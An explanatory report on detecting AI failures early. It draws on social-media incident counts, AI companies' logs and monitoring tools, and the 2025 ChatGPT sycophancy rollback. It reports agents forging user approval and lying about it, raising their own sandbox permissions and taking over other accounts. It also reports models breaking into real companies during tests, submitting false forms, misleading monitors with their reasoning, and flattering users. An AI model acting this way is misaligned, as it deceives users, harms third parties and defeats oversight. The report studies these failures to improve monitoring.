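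Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, and the agent's owner later shared the standing instructions they had given it. The instructions did not explicitly call for such behaviour, and the researchers concluded that the agent's pursuit of its task was a better explanation than malicious prompting. This is unusually good evidence for a case found on social media, although the owner had a reason to look blameless. Whether the case counts as scheming is less clear, because the agent attacked Shambaugh in public and only the second persona looks like concealment.

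Several lower-scoring cases fit the definition better. Claude, working as a coding agent, wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then told the user that the message had come from them. A Gemini agent with permission only to plan reportedly started a second agent that could make changes. After an operator revoked another agent's access to the chat service Discord, that agent took over a different agent's account and kept posting.

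Other cases rely on the AI's own confession. One agent recommended a system design that kept it at the centre, and "admitted" to a bias towards control when the user challenged it. Chatbots often agree with accusations, so the admission may not reliably explain the recommendation. The researchers have similar doubts about cases that depend on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its actions.

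They also concede that the most damaging incidents may have resulted from incompetence. These include a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after a coding agent decided to delete and rebuild an environment, and the loss of about $270,000 in cryptocurrency when an agent sent a stranger far more than requested. Whether such incidents come from misunderstanding or deliberate evasion matters for forecasting, because misunderstandings should become rarer as models improve, while deliberate evasion could become more common and harder to spot.

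Users can only post about deception they notice. The study found no clear cases of models disguising their true reasoning, but the researchers think users would struggle to spot this. If agents learned to hide their misbehaviour well, the number of posts would fall, just as it would if agents became more obedient.

### Why the count rose fivefold

The study's main finding is a 4.9-fold rise in incidents between its first 32 days and its last 32. To check whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour, the researchers compared the rise with two broader counts.

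| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | about 53,450 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

They also fitted a Poisson regression to the daily counts, which gave growth of about 47 percent a month. When they added the two broader counts as controls, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, equivalent to about 27 percent a month. General discussion of AI therefore explains some of the rise, but not most of it. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, given the size of the change.

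Greater use of agents is a plausible explanation for the rise. Suppose people gave agents a million tasks a day in October and five million in February, and one task in 500,000 led to an incident that somebody posted. The count would rise from two a day to ten, almost exactly as it did in the study, even if agents' behaviour didn't change. Neither control would remove this effect, because most complaints about AI don't involve agents and may not grow at the same rate. The study lists nine releases of more capable models and agent tools during the period, including OpenClaw in November. An expert whom Common Dreams quoted on the findings expected "hyperbolic" marketing to push more people into riskier uses.

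Publicity could also have increased reporting, as it did with practolol. The story of the deleted emails spread widely in February, and readers who recognised their own agent's behaviour in it may have posted screenshots they would otherwise not have shared. These would be real and separate incidents, so removing duplicates would not exclude them. They would also be more likely than ordinary complaints to score 5, because the story had shown people what to look for.

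The search terms may also have biased the count toward the end of the period. They include "openclaw", "clawdbot" and "moltbook", names of products that didn't exist or were barely known when the period began. The researchers could measure this bias by repeating the count without those names.

Since so many incidents scored exactly 5, a small improvement in the quality of people's screenshots could also have lifted many posts over the threshold. According to the instructions given to Claude, scores of 7 to 9 should reliably indicate trends, but the headline figure includes every incident that scored 5 or more, and only 30 reached 7. A monthly count of those 30 would be noisy but less sensitive to small changes in how well people document their complaints.

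The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether agents became more inclined to scheme or people just used them more and reported more. If the models are becoming less obedient, their developers should look at how they were trained. Backups and tighter permissions would do more good if the models are no worse but have more users. Finding out which explanation is right requires a measure of total use, such as the number of tasks that agents carry out, and only the companies have that figure.

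### What happened after March 2026

The most serious known events came four months after the study period ended. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had found and contained an AI agent inside its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* attributes the agent to OpenAI's models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

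The posts gave some warning of the kind of behaviour involved. In one published example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted that it was in a read-only sandbox, an environment meant to stop it from changing anything, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. In another, a Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself write permission. A reader in March could reasonably have inferred that agents from more than one company sometimes try to get around technical barriers. But none of the published examples involves hundreds of agents working together or a break-in at another company.

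The posts gave no warning of where the July events would begin, because they came from people using AI products and the events began in the developers' own tests, where there were no customers to take screenshots. Searching Reddit or any other public site as well would not have helped.

The timing is even stronger evidence against the idea that the posts gave a warning. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. The study had found 319 in 32 days of February and March. Unless the project changed its method in between, the count had fallen by roughly half by June, the last full month before Hugging Face's disclosure, which would have reassured anyone watching the total. July's increase might be partly a result of the break-in, since the news could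 have prompted people to post about their own agents.

The project has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 and says that most caused no significant harm, though a growing share are rated more severe. Software developers posted most of the incidents. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 148 new entries of every kind in the AI Incident Database from May to July, and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers the observatory's whole July total in a single entry. A search of posts finds many small failures that news-based collections leave out.

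The study suggests that signals might also be available within minutes, which would matter in an emergency. The public has had to wait longer for results. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported the July figures on 29 August. Monthly totals serve a different purpose from emergency warnings, but the project has not yet shown publicly that it can provide such warnings.

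The individual cases are more useful than the total. Eastern Eye describes agents that imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act. A company that reads this can require approval through a channel its agents can't write to, and can test whether they try to forge approval. These precautions take little effort and make sense even if half the reports are false. In another case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia so that its user could have the place. The harm was trivial, but a developer could test whether the same agent would displace other people when booking hospital appointments.

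### What other public sources could add

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence besides social media posts that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control. They drew on open-source intelligence, in which investigators piece together public information to track weapons programmes and document human-rights abuses. After 14 interviews with specialists in these fields and in cybersecurity and AI, they listed 12 observable traces and rated how feasible each was to monitor and how much it would reveal. The table shows six of them.

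| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of AI systems that disobey or manipulate | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system on other computers | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
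| Entries in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

Only the first two of the 12 rate high on both counts. The first is the observatory's own method. Its rating is not an independent endorsement, because Tommy Shaffer Shane, lead author on *Scheming in the wild*, was the expert adviser on the paper that gives the ratings. The ratings are also expert judgements, and the researchers had no confirmed case of loss of control to test them against.

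The interviewees had most confidence in the third trace. An agent that relies on one of the most capable models has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a few cloud providers, and unusual traffic could reveal it. But the providers hold these records. Bollinger and colleagues write that this traffic can be monitored without privileged access, but they also acknowledge that many of the most revealing traces are proprietary. The second statement seems more accurate, and an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer would leave even less for outsiders to find.

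The paper considers two ways of losing control of an AI agent. In one, an agent escapes the environment it started in and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually exceeds its role while staff check its work less and less. Bollinger and colleagues recommended prioritising the second because the first required abilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated. They published on 23 June 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in 23 days later. Their judgement was reasonable on the public evidence, which lagged behind what was happening inside the companies.

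They conclude that public sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They still think a monitoring system is worth building, because outsiders can run one without permission from governments or AI companies and use its findings to argue for access to private records.

Someone would then have to decide how much evidence justifies an alert. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale that starts at level 0, normal operation. At level 1, worrying behaviour has appeared only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in products in use. The scale suits the observatory's data, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that a behaviour exists, however many of the rest are false positives. By this standard the world had reached at least level 2 by March 2026. Each move up a level could trigger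 a larger response, much as Ansoff proposed for companies, but the level doesn't indicate which system will fail next.

The companies' own records could narrow that down. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a research group that evaluates AI systems, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent in the catalogue managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

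## Searching AI companies' own logs for rare failures

METR's conclusion depends on somebody running the monitoring, and in most cases only the companies can. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a deployment log, a record of what users asked the system and what it said and did. The log provides the denominator that the study of social media posts lacked, as well as the context of each failure. A screenshot may show only an agent deleting a database, while the log also includes the agent's instructions, the commands it tried first and the exact version of the model. The log also contains failures that nobody reported, such as a made-up test result that the user believed.

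People send AI models millions of messages a day, far more than any company's staff could read. Many of the messages are also private, and users would not want staff to read them.

### How Clio sorts conversations

In 2024 Anthropic published Clio, a tool that gets around both problems. Language models read the conversations, and analysts normally see only summaries of large groups of them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

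1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software turns each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a set of centre points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
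4. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Clio then drops clusters that come from too few people, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that analysts can explore on a map.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94 percent in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that rate a billion would cost roughly $490,000.

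Analysts can colour the map by the size of each cluster, its growth or the share of requests Claude refused, and open whatever looks odd, without deciding in advance what to look for. In one large cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them. Someone reading the conversations one at a time would probably have missed the coordination.

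Analysts can also look for disagreement between two measures. A model scored conversations for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared the average score for each cluster of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety filters had flagged that cluster. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements revealed faults in the filters. For example, the filters had often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

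The published safety cases all concern people misusing Claude, so they don't show that Clio can find a model's own malfunctions. Clio is also poorly suited to finding rare malfunctions. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a single bizarre one is grouped with the conversations most similar to it, under a title that describes them instead. Clio also discards clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. Anthropic lifts this rule for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

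### Tests built from real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI have since used logs to look for the model's own mistakes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' replies. For instance, if a user replies that a report the model cited doesn't exist, the complaint is a reason to inspect the previous answer, even if nobody was looking for invented reports. Like a search of social media, though, this method depends on the user noticing the mistake.

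Conversations with one model can also be used to test the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast, and after the release they made the same measurements on real use to check it. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

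The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven. Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. But in the categories that matter most for early warning, those where the rate changed substantially, it was more accurate than that assumption in eight of 11.

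The method's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the test software and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. The researchers also found that their audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But they already knew about the behaviour when they ran this check, and it was fairly common.

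A model is also less likely to recognise such a test, and therefore less likely to behave well only because it is being tested. When the researchers asked a model whether conversations came from tests, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from each traditional test.

Agents are harder to test because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools. Running an unreleased agent with real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate trial using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model therefore imitated the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and the tools' past responses, the simulated sessions were realistic enough that a model trying to tell them from the real ones was right only about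 half the time.

### What an empty sample rules out

If reviewers examine *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no failures, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

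| Conversations examined without a failure | Rate is probably below | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

An AI system with no failures in a sample of a million conversations could still have 3,000 failures in a billion. That number would hardly matter if the failures were rude replies, but it would matter a great deal if they were break-ins at other companies.

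Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's real use at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more (the limit in the table's second row). Their audit after the release found none. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10 percent.

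The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Low precision is a problem too, as it was with the social media posts. The sample must also resemble future use, and it may not after the company releases a new model or gives the old one new tools.

### Extrapolating from small probabilities

The rule of three counts every harmless answer the same, although some may have been close calls. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that got a safe answer once could get a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour.

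Researchers can estimate how often a model gives bad answers to a question by asking it many times and counting them. This takes a lot of computation, and 500 attempts will usually miss an answer with a one-in-a-million chance. If they are interested in one specific harmful answer, they can calculate its probability without waiting for it to appear. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and multiplying the probabilities along that answer gives the chance that the model will produce it. Like the nuclear calculation, this estimates how close a harmless event came to being a harmful one.

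Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The researchers found that its logarithm tends to follow a power law:

−log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*b*)

*C* and *b* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the sample. The left-hand side is roughly the number of zeros in the odds, and it shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third each time (*C* is 13.5 and *b* is 0.176).

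| One query in ... | ... has at least this chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | forecast |
| 1 billion | nearly 1 in 2 | forecast |

A company that tested these 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers. It could still infer from the trend that a billion queries would probably include one that gets a harmful answer almost half the time. Small risks also add up, so a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

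Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to predict the most dangerous one among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. Because the probabilities were so small, the errors still averaged less than two percentage points. Underestimating the danger is the worse error in a safety test, and the method did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

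The researchers also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a company might give a customer-service or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Some instructions made the model more likely to choose the bad option. When no instructions in the sample had raised that probability above 0.5, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

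The largest deployment in these experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the sample. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The experiments also used the same type of query throughout. In practice, attackers adapt to the model, and customers use it in ways its developer didn't foresee. A few queries of an entirely different kind could be much more dangerous than the trend suggests.

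The method also needs someone to define the behaviour first, so it can't warn of a failure that nobody has thought of. The researchers suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities while a model is in use, so that a company could see a known danger approaching and act before the first failure.

### What Anthropic found in its old tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, the company had found three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest from April.

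In all three, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open through a misunderstanding. One fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

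The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks, so a search of news reports or social media would have found nothing. The evidence was in the transcripts, where Opus 4.7 acknowledged in all four runs that its target was real.

Nobody had read the transcripts of the six runs involved in the three break-ins, which made up about one run in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests, a few in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample of one transcript in ten would have had a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including any of the six, and the reviewing software would still have had to recognise the break-in.

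Anthropic reported in September that its AI-assisted July search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff had found a set of transcripts that the search missed. These contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each would have needed about 450 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

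The January break-in could have been a valuable warning. It happened roughly three months before the next one, in a test built by the same outside firm, and in both cases someone had left the internet connection open. Anyone who had understood the transcript could have ordered a check of the firm's other tests with little effort, and might have prevented the later attacks. The signal was hardly weak, since real damage had already begun, but nobody read the transcript for about seven months. In foresight terms, the surveillance filter failed inside the company that held the evidence.

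Reading the transcripts did not settle why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. When the signs of a real network were clearer, Mythos 5 still usually continued, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

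Further searching turned up less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

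One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages on 18 July when it told the police it might have information about an unsolved murder. The message went to spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, ten weeks after Claude sent it, because the company reviewed cybersecurity tests first and tests it considered lower-risk last.

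Novaknown also relays press reports that Claude submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. If these dates are right, the May application was an early signal, about three months before the others. A simple response would have been to block the agents in that test from submitting forms.

Other companies besides Anthropic have had such incidents. OpenAI has published cases, and Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September 2026.

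### Missing logs and misleading records

Test transcripts contain no customers' secrets, so a company can search them freely, but it has less freedom to search records of ordinary use. Clio's published results exclude business customers, and even its safety investigations leave out some organisations with "zero retention" agreements. The 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study included none from business accounts, the company's coding agent Codex, or developers who connect their own software to the models. Agents do much of their riskier work in these settings, so the logs that are easiest to search may contain few of the failures that developers complain about on social media.

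Outside researchers generally can't use private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outsider to roughly check a chatbot, but WildChat is too old to be much use for checking agents.

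A company can also fail to record the relevant events. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous requests by about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting also switched off the logging of flagged messages, so no reviewer saw them. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later searched them with a model. If it had deleted them, nobody could have found out what the contractors had asked for.

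Retention periods limit how far back a search can go. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after 90 days, the evidence of the January break-in would have been gone before anyone looked for it. Keeping users' conversations for years would preserve similar evidence, but it would also expose those users to leaks, court orders and snooping by employees. A compromise is to delete most conversations quickly and keep the few that a monitor flags, although this loses the evidence of any failure the monitor misses. Companies have much less reason to delete the records of their own tests.

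Human reviewers can dismiss a good signal that software has found. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks for its models faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each task the software flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag, which should catch more faults but will also give reviewers more work.

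Developers have no central log of what open-weight models do when people download them and run them on their own computers. Users may keep records, but the developer can't search them or count how often the model fails across all its users. If a downloaded agent deletes files once in every 100,000 tasks, its developer would have to learn this from complaints or tests.

Existing logs may also become harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The reasoning they do write out can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's arguments that the internet was a simulation.

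## The ChatGPT sycophancy update of April 2025

Nobody read the transcript of Anthropic's January break-in for seven months. In April 2025, by contrast, some of OpenAI's expert testers told the company before launch that a new version of ChatGPT seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it four days later because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they proposed, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

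The April update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI explained what had happened briefly on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published an account in The New York Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

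### What OpenAI knew before the release

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. A version that staff called HH won.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
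| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users liked HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | | None in the release process |

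The last row is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. OpenAI staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned that work into a check before release. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

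Even a small test might have detected the change. Suppose the old version praises 20 out of 100 terrible business plans and the new one praises 40. The difference of 20 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the channel was about GPT-4o in general rather than HH, since OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the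 risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Neither account reproduces what the testers wrote.

### The suspected cause in training

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and training makes the replies that score well on several reward signals more likely. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

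OpenAI suspects that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the total reward for a reply is

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *m* + *w* × *u*

where *m* is its score on the main signal, *u* is its score for pleasing users and *w* is the weight on pleasing users. A candid reply has *m* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.4, while a flattering one has *m* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.9. Three proposed changes would each raise *w* by 0.07.

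| Version of the training | *w* | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| With any one change | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| With all three | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The three changes together would make the training start to favour flattery, but an engineer who tested them one at a time would find that it still favoured the candid reply.

The real weights are not public, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The system message, standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

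### Why the favourable numbers won

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few testers' subjective impressions. The company released the update, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered this decision the company's biggest mistake.

The A/B test was not fully independent of the training it evaluated. The training had newly rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and the test used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training rewards flattery and the test counts it as an improvement. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have corrected this bias.

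Later experiments support this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who got the sycophantic one were about 25 percent more convinced afterward that they were right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. Yet across the paper's three experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them. Fortune (2026) reports that they also judged the two kinds of reply about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery. The experiments measured people's intentions after one exchange, not what they later did, but an A/B test relies on much the same immediate reactions.

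The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but annoy users once they are everywhere (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). In its first account, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Commercial incentives also favored HH. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team, and HH did well on it. The testers had no comparable number to weigh against it. OpenAI could block a launch because of safety evaluations, but it had no formal rule allowing it to block one because of a problem with the model's personality.

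### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

Users noticed at once. One posted a screenshot of ChatGPT calling their claim to be a god and a prophet "incredibly powerful". According to VentureBeat (2025), another user proposed selling excrement on a stick, and the chatbot called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. More worryingly, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

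The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to a complaint on the Friday and agreed that the model felt like a yes-man. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system message to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

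This was much faster than the seven months between the first RotaShield report and the vaccine's suspension. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, the fault was obvious within a few messages, and anyone could post the evidence. The company also had the old version ready. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was very bad at being a sycophant. Fewer users would notice and post examples of more skilful flattery.

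At least one public complaint came before the update. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces an 18 April post in which the software engineer Craig Weiss called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". Weiss may have been in the A/B test, or he may have been describing the version OpenAI released on 27 March. When Altman announced a fix, he blamed "the last couple of" updates, so the problem probably began before the update.

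### Harm before and after the four days

OpenAI wrote that the restored version gave more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of this harm. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family.

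OpenAI had an earlier signal of this more serious problem than the testers' doubts. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, or was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI therefore took about five months to respond to the emails with a new model, compared with two days to recognise the fault in HH.

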